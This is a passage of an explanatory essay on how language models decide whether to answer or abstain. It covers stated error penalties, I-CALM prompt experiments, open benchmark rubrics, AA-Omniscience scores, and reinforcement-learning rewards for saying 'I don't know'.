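| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 100% | 44% | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 96% | 68% | −0.34 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 0.21 |

The prompt made every model abstain far more, mostly on questions it would have answered wrongly. GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and only 19% of those that would have been right. In 14 of the 15 combinations of five models and three question sets, the share of wrong answers was lower than with a prompt that offered no reward for abstaining, and in the other it was equal.

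But all three models still answered too often for the announced payoffs. A model that always replied "I don't know" would have scored 0.4 per question, more than any of them did. At a threshold of 70%, a model should answer only when its chance of being wrong is at most 30%, yet more than 30% of each model's answers were wrong.

GPT-5 mini did better by this measure with a plainer prompt, which told it only to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. It answered 29% of the questions, got 22% of those wrong and would have scored about 0.45. Zong and colleagues consider that too many abstentions, because the model withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. They judge a prompt mainly by how well the abstentions pick out errors, which is reasonable but doesn't show whether the model applied the stated price. The same prompt made Llama abstain on almost everything.

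The researchers also removed one part of the prompt at a time for GPT-5 mini. Without the payoffs, it answered 76% of the questions instead of 56%, and 43% of its answers were wrong. Without the five principles, which state no price, it answered 68% and got 42% of those wrong. Without the request for a confidence, it answered 25% and got 26% of those wrong. The abstention rate therefore depended heavily on parts of the prompt other than the announced price.

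The limits of the approach are clearest when payoffs are extreme. The error rate in the top row of this table matches the rate for the prompt without the five principles.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | Threshold implied | GPT-5 mini's answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 41.8% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 44.5% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Always abstain | 28.5% |

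GPT-5 mini's error rate stayed about the same when the penalty for an error was made a hundred times as large, although it should then have answered only when it was almost certain. In the bottom row, where no answer could be worth giving, it still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right. It abstained more with a penalty of 1 than with none, but raising the penalty further had little effect. Zong and colleagues note that earlier research found the same insensitivity to the size of the penalty.

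A claimant who tells such a model that an error would hurt her nine times as much as a right answer would help may therefore be treated the same as a student. An operator may do better by announcing a higher reward for abstaining, since GPT-5 mini responded more to that. Payoffs of +1, −1 and +0.8 imply the same 90% threshold as L = 9. But the operator would still have to measure the threshold the model actually applies, because the announced threshold predicts it poorly. All three models in the main comparison are small or inexpensive, and larger ones may follow stated payoffs more closely.

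### Inferring the stakes from context

Sometimes a model can infer the stakes from the conversation. "I was hit by a van in March" suggests a claimant, and "for my torts exam" suggests a student. A model that used such clues could serve both groups without asking them anything. OpenAI's guidance similarly calls for more caution and more explicit uncertainty when a mistake could cost a lot of money or cause physical harm, and it lets context and a user's history modify many of the defaults. In one of its examples, a user asks for the Giants' roster. If the model remembers that the user is a fan of the San Francisco baseball team, it may give that team's roster, but without context it should not guess which Giants the user means.

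How good does the inference have to be? If the chatbot abstains whenever it takes someone for a claimant, the average score is

0.36 × (1 − f) − 0.20 × (1 − s),

where s is the share of claimants it recognises and f is the share of students it mistakes for claimants. If it recognises 80% of claimants and misjudges 10% of students, the average is 0.28. If it recognises half the claimants and misjudges 30% of students, the average is 0.15, slightly worse than answering everyone. Because students are so much more common, a fairly small rate of false alarms can cancel the benefit.

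Abstaining can be better even when the user is probably not a claimant. If the probability that the user is a claimant is π, the average penalty is 1 + 8π. At p = 0.7, abstaining is better once that average exceeds 2.33, which happens when π is above one in six.

A question's wording often gives too little evidence for even this. "How long do I have to sue after a car accident?" could come from either group. OpenAI writes that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation", including what the user will do with the answer and what other safeguards exist.

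Those other safeguards matter because the threshold depends on the harm of abstaining as well as the harm of an error. Zong and colleagues describe an injured person who asks friends about a filing deadline. They suggest that a friend who has just filed a case in the same court might reasonably answer, especially if the deadline is close and the person can't afford a lawyer. A model that accounted only for the serious harm of a mistake would become more cautious with this person, who may have nowhere else to turn. It would also have to infer whether the person has other help, which people rarely mention in a question.

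Zong and colleagues stated their payoffs, so their experiments are only indirect evidence about whether models infer stakes from context. They give some reason for doubt, because a model that hardly reacts to an explicit penalty of 100 may not react to an implied one either. But a model may have learned more about caution from conversations about injuries and lawsuits than from abstract points. A direct test would put the same questions in two settings, such as a quiz and a court filing, and use forced answers to check whether the model requires a higher chance of being right in the court filing.

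Inferring users' stakes also makes a model less predictable. If two people asked the same question, one might get an answer and the other an abstention, without either knowing what the model had assumed about them. The model can reduce this problem by stating its assumption and letting the user decide whether to rely on the answer, as in "If this is for an exam, the answer is probably two years. If you have a real claim, check with a lawyer now."

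### Giving an answer with a confidence

The chatbot can hand over the decision more precisely by stating its 70% confidence along with its answer. Students, whose threshold is 50%, use the answer, and claimants, whose threshold is 90%, treat it as an abstention and call a lawyer. The average score is 0.36, the same as if the chatbot had known who was asking. The best argument for stating a confidence is that each user can apply her own threshold without the developer having to know it.

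A developer can score such replies by averaging over the thresholds users might have. A right answer scores 1, an error 0 and an abstention t. Let q be the stated confidence, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose that t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

- A user with t below q acts on the answer and scores y.
- A user with t above q ignores the answer and scores t.

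The average over all users is the integral of y from 0 to q plus the integral of t from q to 1:

qy + (1 − q²)/2.

Since y is either 0 or 1, y² = y, and therefore (y − q)² = y − 2qy + q². Substituting this gives

average score = ½(1 + y − (y − q)²).

The squared term is the Brier score, so scoring a model by its squared error, with a bonus for being right, is equivalent to averaging its performance over every price from t = 0 to t = 1.

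The expected value of this score is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the model states q, the expected score is pq + (1 − q²)/2, which is (p − q)²/2 below the maximum. The table shows the effect for p = 0.7.

| Stated confidence | What users do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Everyone ignores the answer | 0.500 |
| 50% | Users with t below 0.5 act on it | 0.725 |
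| 70% | Users with t below 0.7 act on it | 0.745 |
| 90% | Users with t below 0.9 act on it | 0.725 |
| 100% | Everyone acts on it | 0.700 |

Stating the true confidence scores 0.045 higher than having everyone act on the answer. Its gain over the better of two policies, everyone acting on the answer or everyone ignoring it, is largest, at 0.125, when p = 0.5, because each policy then suits only half the users.

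Tan and colleagues prove that truthful confidence is optimal for any continuous mix of thresholds, even an uneven one, though other confidences can tie with it if some thresholds never occur. In the lawsuit example, students and claimants would each make the same decision at any stated confidence between 50% and 90%, so a score based on those two groups alone would be the same for an honest 70% and an inflated 85%.

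The result also depends on the unit in which the scores are averaged. If we use the error penalty L instead of the abstention reward, the same even spread of thresholds gives q points for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A wrong answer then loses 3.6 points at 99% confidence and 5.9 at 99.9%, and the loss grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%, whereas squared error caps it. Both formulas reward honesty, but the logarithmic one gives more weight to people who would be harmed most by an error. Tan and colleagues show that it also penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence of the same size. Choosing between the formulas raises the same difficulty as comparing a student's points with a claimant's.

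### When users or the numbers fall short

All this assumes that people act on the confidence they see, and some don't. In the Serengeti experiment by Bondi and colleagues, participants tended to follow the model's uncertain predictions even when those predictions were wrong. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, none of the uncertainty displays reliably improved participants' accuracy.

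If a share d of claimants act on the 70% answer anyway, the average falls to 0.36 − 0.20d. Even if they all do, the result is no worse than answering everyone without stating a confidence, provided the students still use the answer. But each claimant who ignores the stated confidence loses 2 points that an abstention would have saved. With 90% claimants and 10% students instead, abstaining for everyone would be better if more than about 1 claimant in 45 ignored it.

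The model's stated confidence must also be accurate. Tan and colleagues cite several findings that language models are overconfident, both before and after reinforcement learning. In the I-CALM experiments, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across all questions was 10 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, 33 for Gemini and 45 for Llama. Llama was right on 48.5% of the questions it chose to answer, and the gap on those questions was 50 points. If that gap was entirely overconfidence, Llama's average stated confidence on them was about 98%.

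At p = 0.7, overstating the confidence by 10 percentage points lowers the average score by only 0.005. Overstating it by 30 removes the whole benefit, because everyone acts on an answer with a stated confidence of 100%. Even when the average loss is small, some users can lose a lot. If the chatbot states 91% for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, each claimant now acts on it and loses 2 points, while the students lose nothing because they would have used it anyway.

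An operator can correct some of this by comparing stated confidence with accuracy on questions whose answers are known. If answers given at 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, the product can display 70%. The operator can also leave the numbers uncorrected and use them only to decide which answers to withhold. Zong and colleagues compared this method with I-CALM by showing the most confident answers until the share shown matched I-CALM's. For GPT-5 mini, 32% of the answers selected by stated confidence were wrong, against 36% with I-CALM. The two methods were almost level for Gemini, and I-CALM did better for Llama, with 52% wrong against 57%. But a cutoff chosen by the operator still applies the same threshold to every user.

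Current chatbots may not state their confidence as a number. By default, OpenAI wants its models to express uncertainty in ordinary phrases, such as "I think" or "It might be", and to avoid percentages unless a user or operator asks for them. Such phrases are easier to read, but a claimant can't compare "I think" with a threshold of 90%. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, unhedged answers were right only about 60% of the time, so she couldn't have assumed that an answer without a hedge met her threshold either.

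A developer who knows roughly what range of stakes to expect can have the model state its confidence only when users with different stakes would need different responses. In the lawsuit example, the chatbot can abstain when its chance of being right is below 50%, since neither group would benefit from the answer, and answer without a number above 90%, since both would. Between 50% and 90%, it can give the answer with its confidence and tell people with a real claim to confirm the deadline with a lawyer.

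## Building the price into an evaluation

A developer who sets a chatbot's default knows that she is choosing an error penalty L. People who write tests for language models also choose one, usually without stating it, and developers then compete on the scores. In November 2025, three chatbots gave wrong answers to the question "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". On a test that reports plain accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, each of these invented answers would score 0, the same as "I don't know".

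Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026) that this kind of scoring helps to explain why models still guess. The article develops their September 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong grading

The argument requires three assumptions about a test question: every response scores 1 or 0, an abstention always scores 0, and some other response would score 1. Even if the model has no idea which response is right, it can assign each plausible one a probability of being right. Those probabilities add up to at least 1, because at least one response must be right, so at least one probability is above zero. Giving that response has a positive expected score and abstaining always scores zero, so abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes.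 This is the ordinary exam again, with t = 0 and c = 1, where an abstention scores the same as an error.

The proof doesn't establish how much guessing raises a score, and it doesn't cover tests that count "I don't know" as a correct answer. The Bias Benchmark for QA is one such test. In one of its questions, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the model has to answer who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is "I don't know", because the question gives no evidence against either person.

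Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, from four leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The ten include multiple-choice exams, competition mathematics, repairs to real software and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from dozens of fields.

The tenth, WildBench, gives a little credit for abstaining. It uses language models to rate replies to real users' requests on a 10-point scale. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and "I don't know" would probably be one of these. A fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a plausible invention can still score higher than an abstention.

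Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which compares models' stated confidence with their accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue that this error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that stated 0% confidence in every answer would have no calibration error if all its answers were wrong, and the largest possible error if they were all correct.

The survey covered only ten benchmarks, which the researchers chose for their influence, mostly from leaderboards as they stood in June 2025. One of those leaderboards has since stopped updating. A penalty of zero is also sometimes reasonable. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a benchmark, it argued that models should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail can be useful in programming. If a programmer sees that a software repair has failed as soon as she runs her tests, the failure does little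 more harm than an abstention would.

### Penalties that the question doesn't mention

Many exams deduct marks for wrong answers, and an evaluator can do the same for models. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of that model. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so L is 1 and the threshold is 50%. They consider this threshold arguably better than the threshold of zero under plain accuracy, but not suitable everywhere, because a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up elevator capacity limit.

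Evaluators have traditionally applied such penalties only when they add up the scores, so the model has no information about the penalty when it answers. The table gives the expected total score for four policies on the earlier batch of a hundred questions, where a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions, 70% on each of 25 and 30% on each of 15.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
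|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 | 79 | 21 | 79 | 58 | 16 | −110 |
| Answer all but the 15 hardest | 74.5 | 10.5 | 74.5 | 64 | 43 | −20 |
| Answer only the 60 easiest | 57 | 3 | 57 | 54 | 48 | 30 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model has the same knowledge in every row. If a developer tunes it for hospital use to answer only the 60 easiest questions, it loses 54 to 64 on a test with a hidden penalty of 1, but would win if the hidden penalty were 3. A model's score under a hidden penalty therefore depends partly on its knowledge and partly on whether its threshold happens to match the evaluator's.

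### Open rubrics

An open rubric removes this luck by stating the scoring rule in the prompt. For the net score, Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the two scores and the 50% threshold. For ordinary accuracy, they suggest the wording "only fully correct answers receive credit (so make your best guess if unsure)".

A model that follows the rubric can use the best policy in each column of the table and score 79, 64, 48 and 30. A guess at L = 0 is then not a sign of unreliability, because the evaluator asked the model to guess. To do well at every penalty, a model needs knowledge and the ability to identify its doubtful answers reliably.

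In their experiment, the researchers stated the price as a reward for abstaining because the reward equals the threshold, which makes the incentive easier to understand. A small comparison suggested that stating it as a penalty led to similar results. In the I-CALM experiments, though, GPT-5 mini reacted to a larger reward for abstaining and hardly at all to a larger penalty, so evaluators should publish the wording they use.

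Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to add open rubrics to the benchmarks that developers already report. They doubt that new hallucination tests would be enough, because a model that abstains more can score higher on one such test while scoring lower on all the accuracy tests.

### An experiment with four models

To compare the incentives, Kalai and colleagues took a simple method of reducing hallucinations and asked which kind of scoring would favour adopting it. The method is a consistency check with three steps:

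1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers are consistent.
3. If they are, the user gets the first answer. If not, the user gets "I don't know".

They applied it to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They first gave the models the questions alone, then added rubrics with abstention rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At L = 0, abstaining can't score higher than answering, so they replaced the check with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers.

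The table shows the average score per question, first without the method and then with it.

| Model | L = 0, no rubric | L = 1, no rubric | L = 0, open rubric | L = 1, open rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
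| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered plain accuracy, shown in the first column, for every model, so a developer who looked only at that column would reject the check. In the other three columns the check raised every score, and all the differences are statistically significant.

The first two columns also show how the check changed the answers. GPT-5 alone was right on 49% of the questions and wrong on about 44%. With the check, it was right on 42% and wrong on about 14%. It lost 7 right answers and avoided 30 wrong ones per hundred questions, which is worthwhile when L is above 7/30, or about 0.23. Gemini had the least favourable ratio, losing 10 right answers and avoiding 19 wrong ones, but the check is still worthwhile for it when L is above about 0.5.

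The second column suggests that a hidden penalty of 1 already gives developers a reason to adopt the check. Stating the rubric mainly helped models without the check, raising GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok from 0.02 to 0.22. With the check in place, stating the rubric added only 0.02 to 0.05. The results therefore give more support to penalising errors than to announcing the penalty, at least as a way to get this method adopted.

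The gains at L = 0 under an open rubric need careful interpretation because they came from choosing between two guesses, not from abstaining. The researchers can fairly reply that a system can switch methods only if it knows the scoring. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 just because the rubric called for guessing. Without the rubric, it abstained on about a third of the questions, so its accuracy understated how much it could recall. An open rubric also put GPT-5 mini, which often abstains, ahead of o4-mini on accuracy.

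At the two higher penalties, the method again raised the scores of all four models. Without it, every model scored below zero, which is worse than replying "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. If a model estimated its chances of being correct accurately and followed the rubric, it could not average below zero, because it would answer only when its expected score was positive.

Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence. Another possible cause is that the models estimated their chances of being right well enough but did not apply the threshold. With one exception, they abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not by enough. Confidence figures for each answer would help separate the two causes.

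The consistency check has drawbacks that the scores leave out. It calls the model three times for each question, and it doesn't catch a mistake that the model makes twice. The researchers also used each model's default settings and did not adjust for cost, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the four models. They didn't test whether developers adopt whatever raises their headline score, though that is plausible.

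### Reservations and criticism

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a rubric are closer to real use, because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to follow stated rubrics and still guess in ordinary conversation. They suggest that tests without a rubric could be useful if the evaluator set a suitable penalty for each context. Such tests would measure whether a model can estimate how serious an error would be without being told, though the evaluator would have to estimate this first.

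They also acknowledge that three outcomes (right, wrong and abstained) are too few to handle hedged answers. If a grader gives "I would guess Tbilisi" the same score as "Tbilisi", the test doesn't reward the hedge.

Kate Soule, who directs technical product management for IBM's Granite models, agrees that current tests put accuracy above everything else. But in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, she points out that a model that says "I don't know" to every question is not very useful either. An error penalty only partly solves this problem, because such a model scores zero, which is poor on an easy test but good on a hard test with a high penalty.

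OpenAI's web article *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer whatever the model's size or tools. The problem is therefore unlikely to disappear as models become more accurate, even with web search. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, are an example. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the start-up Oumi ran the 4,326 SimpleQA questions through Google for the *New York Times*. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October, when they used Gemini 2, and 91% in February, with Gemini 3. If all the other replies were wrong, the score at L = 9 rose from −0.50 to 0.10, just above the 0 that a system would get by always abstaining.

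Google spokesperson Ned Adriance disputed that study, saying that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and doesn't reflect what people search for. Part of this complaint also applies to the experiment by Kalai and colleagues.

Mistakes in an answer key matter more when errors carry a penalty L. If a share k of the key is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores 1 − k − Lk on average. With 5% of the key wrong, that is 0.95 at L = 0, 0.90 at L = 1 and 0.50 at L = 9. If more than 10% were wrong, then at L = 9 even an answer that was certainly true would score worse on average than abstaining. Evaluators need to check the key before using high penalties.

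The choice of questions can also make a model look overconfident. The Decoder notes that SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one model failed in an earlier screening. Suppose a model is 80% confident on each of a hundred questions and gets 80 right, so its confidence is accurate. Other models also answered 40 of those 80 correctly, so an evaluator removes them. The model is right on only 67% of the remaining 60, and its total score at L = 3 falls from 20 to −20. This selection may explain some of the negative scores in the four-model experiment. A developer who wants to know whether a model is overconfident with her users should test it on questions those users ask.

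### What current models score

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test with an error penalty, run by Artificial Analysis. The test began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and they are hard enough that only an expert should know the answers. Models get no search tools. The index is the net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, on a scale from −100 to 100.

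The prompt instructs a model to answer only if it is confident and states that abstaining is better than being wrong, but it omits the size of the rubric's penalty. With L = 1, an answer that is 55% likely to be right is worth giving, but few people would call that confident. A model that follows the prompt literally will therefore abstain more often than it should to maximize its score.

Partial answers score 0, the same as abstentions. If the right figure is 24.8, a model that replies "25" scores no better than one that replies "I don't know", although many users would find "25" useful.

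When the test launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. It got 36% of the questions right, so it must have got about 31% wrong. GPT-5 got 39% right but about 49% wrong, for a score of roughly −10. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that always abstained would have come fourth, though even the most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions.

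Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise since 2025 does not come from easier questions. Models also do not seem to have memorised the published part of the test, since average scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points across 86 models.

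The table shows roughly how many points per hundred questions two of the leaders would score at other penalties, based on the published figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6 | 4.6 | 59 | 54 | 45 | 17 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fable has the highest accuracy of any model listed, but it beats Carbon only when L is below about 0.5. Carbon's score stays above zero even at L = 9. Without the consistency check, none of the four models tested in February 2026 scored above zero at L = 3, although they answered a different set of questions. These scores are for answers the models gave under one prompt, and Fable might have abstained more if the prompt had included a 9-point penalty for errors.

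Artificial Analysis also ranks models by hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%. It isn't among the top three on net score, so it can have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 highest for accuracy, but Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate. In March, The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported that an early version of Grok 4.20 had set a record on this measure but scored 48 on Artificial Analysis's general index, against 57 for the leaders. A model that always abstained would rank first on hallucination rate, with a rate of zero.

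That measure now affects a prominent leaderboard. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on an earlier version of the general index, reported that hallucination rates were one of the few areas where the leading models differed. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists weights for version 5.0 of 10% for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% for the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate). This partly answers the complaint that leaderboards ignore hallucination, but two thirds of that combined weight goes to accuracy, which has no penalty for errors.

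Combining the two rates can also penalize a right answer. If the index simply adds them with those weights, a model that always abstains gets 5 of the 15 available points. Now suppose a model with 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions turns one abstention into a right answer. Its accuracy rises by one percentage point, which adds 0.10 points to the index. But its hallucination rate rises from 22/32 to 22/31, because the denominator has one fewer response. That subtracts 0.11 points, so the index falls slightly. With a score of right answers minus L times wrong answers, replacing an abstention with a right answer always adds one point.

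### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems with a few changes to an existing benchmark.

1. **State the price and vary it.** Add an open rubric to each question and run the whole test separately at L = 0, 1, 3 and 9. If the model has one known use, add the penalty for that use.
2. **Run the test once with no rubric.** This is closer to what users type, and it shows what the model does when nobody has named a price.
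3. **Score every run at every penalty.** A model that responds properly to the rubric should get its best score at L = 9 from the run that announced L = 9. If the run that announced L = 0 does as well, the announcement made no useful difference.
4. **Include a model that always abstains.** Its score is zero at every penalty, and it costs nothing to run. Any model below that line would have served users better by declining every question, if the penalty is right for them.
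5. **Publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each run.** Partial answers need their own column if the grader recognises them.

A test with a high penalty also needs more questions, because a few errors can change the result. For a model with Carbon's results, a 500-question test has a margin of error of about 5 points per hundred questions at L = 1 and about 18 at L = 9, which is slightly more than Carbon's score. With 6,000 questions, the margin at L = 9 falls to about 5.

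Publishing the three shares lets readers score the models at a penalty the evaluator never considered. The clinic whose fallback was a $20 consultation had a penalty of about 8. Its managers could use the shares of right and wrong answers to calculate that, at that penalty, Carbon would score about 22 points per hundred questions and Fable about −108. They would still need to repeat the test with medical questions and their own penalty in the prompt.

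## Building the price into training

The clinic's managers could compare models at a penalty of 8, but they had to choose from the models available. A developer can instead train a model using the penalty. If the training works, the model abstains when it should, even if the prompt doesn't state the penalty.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TruthRL, a simple scheme of this kind that another group introduced in 2025. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, as in the net score. If the model's chance of being right is p, the average reward for answering is 2p − 1, so the threshold t is 0.5 for every question and every user.

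A developer can raise the threshold by increasing the penalty, or by keeping the penalty at 1 and giving abstentions a reward r, which puts the threshold at (1 + r)/2.

### How the reward changes the model

Most of the experiments in this section use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close relative. One round of GRPO works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, often eight.
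2. A program gives each response its reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If a group contains two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, with rewards of 1, −1 and 0 respectively, the average reward is −0.375. The advantages are 1.60 for a right answer, 0.44 for the abstention and −0.73 for a wrong answer, so training makes abstaining on this question more common. With five right answers and two wrong ones, the abstention's advantage is −0.44, so training makes abstaining less common. The ordinary reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, would give the abstention the same negative advantage as a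 wrong answer in both cases.

The penalty has an effect only if the group contains an abstention. When all eight responses are answers, there are only two possible rewards, and step 3 produces the same advantages at every L. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) points out the same problem in its version of the reward. A model that never abstains can't learn to abstain this way, however high the penalty.

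### Varying the penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) use the name "Reinforced Hesitation" for training with an adjustable penalty. They first tried stating the penalty in the prompt. Eleven leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, even when the stated penalty was 100. Similarly, GPT-5 mini hardly reacted to the size of the stated penalty in the I-CALM experiments.

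They then trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, at each of six penalties. The task was a logic puzzle about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model got about 84% of puzzles right and almost never abstained. At L = 1 it got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%. At L = 10 it abstained on about a third of the puzzles, including nearly all the hard ones, and got more than 99% of the rest right.

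At L = 20 the model abstained on every puzzle and so scored zero. The model trained at L = 10 would have scored 0.56 points per puzzle under the same penalty of 20, so training failed to find a better policy that the same small model could learn. One likely reason is that a penalty of 20 makes avoiding an error worth twenty times as much as turning an abstention into a right answer. Early in training, when the model still makes many mistakes, abstaining is the quickest way to raise the reward. Even at L = 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles at one stage before it recovered.

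Results were smoother on hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, with the larger Qwen3.5-4B. The left half of the table gives percentages, and the right half gives the points each model would score per hundred problems at three penalties.

| Trained at | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | about 0 | 89 | 77 | −25 |
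| L = 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | about 6 | 88 | 81 | 25 |
| L = 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 63 | 60 | 35 |

Each of these three models does best at the penalty it trained on. The first step in caution gives up only 1 right answer per hundred problems and avoids about 5 wrong ones. The second gives up about 25 right answers to avoid 3.5 wrong ones. About 88% of the additional answers withheld in the second step would have been right, slightly below the 91% threshold that L = 10 implies, so withholding them is barely worthwhile. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained models at L = 2 and L = 5. Across all five penalties, the model trained at the matching penalty came first at three, and a model trained at a neighbouring penalty came first at the other two.

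A system can also respond to an abstention by passing the question to a less cautious model. Mohamadi and colleagues tried the L = 10 model first and moved down to L = 5, 2, 1 and 0 until one answered. This got 90.0% of the MATH problems right with 1.6 queries per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the L = 0 model got 91.1% right with ten times as many queries. The chain saves computing, but it brings the errors back up to 10%. If it stops before the L = 0 model, it scores 82 points at L = 1, hardly more than the L = 1 model scores alone.

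### Varying the reward for abstaining

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the penalty at 1 and varied the abstention reward r. They trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The cells show the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Abstention reward r | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
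|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

At r = −0.5 neither model abstained, which is sensible because even a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. At r = 0 Granite abstained five times as often as Qwen. Much of this gap may also be sensible, because when neither model could abstain, Granite was right on 47% of the questions, just below the 50% threshold, and Qwen on 68%.

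Other cells look like failures of training. After training at r = 0, Qwen gave about 10 fewer right answers per hundred questions and made almost as many errors as before. Its score under the training reward fell from 38 points per hundred questions to 29. At r = 0.3, the score rose from 40 to 50. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so each percentage has a margin of error of up to 10 points, and the drop at r = 0 may be partly chance.

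Before training, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of the MATH problems. After training with r = −0.25, it never abstained, presumably because hardly any group contained an abstention to reward. It got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong.

To get around this, the researchers first fine-tuned Granite on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After further training with r = −0.5, it got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. Jha and colleagues present this as halving the errors for a loss of about 10 points of accuracy, which is true relative to the untrained model. Relative to the model trained only with reinforcement learning, it gave up 31 right answers per hundred questions to avoid 8 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if L is above about 3.9, but r = −0.5 corresponds to L = 1/3. Labelling only the questions that Granite had got wrong as "I don't know"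 did worse still, with 21% right and 34% wrong. The researchers attribute this to the high share of such labels, about 60%, from which the model didn't recover.

### A reward that follows the success rate

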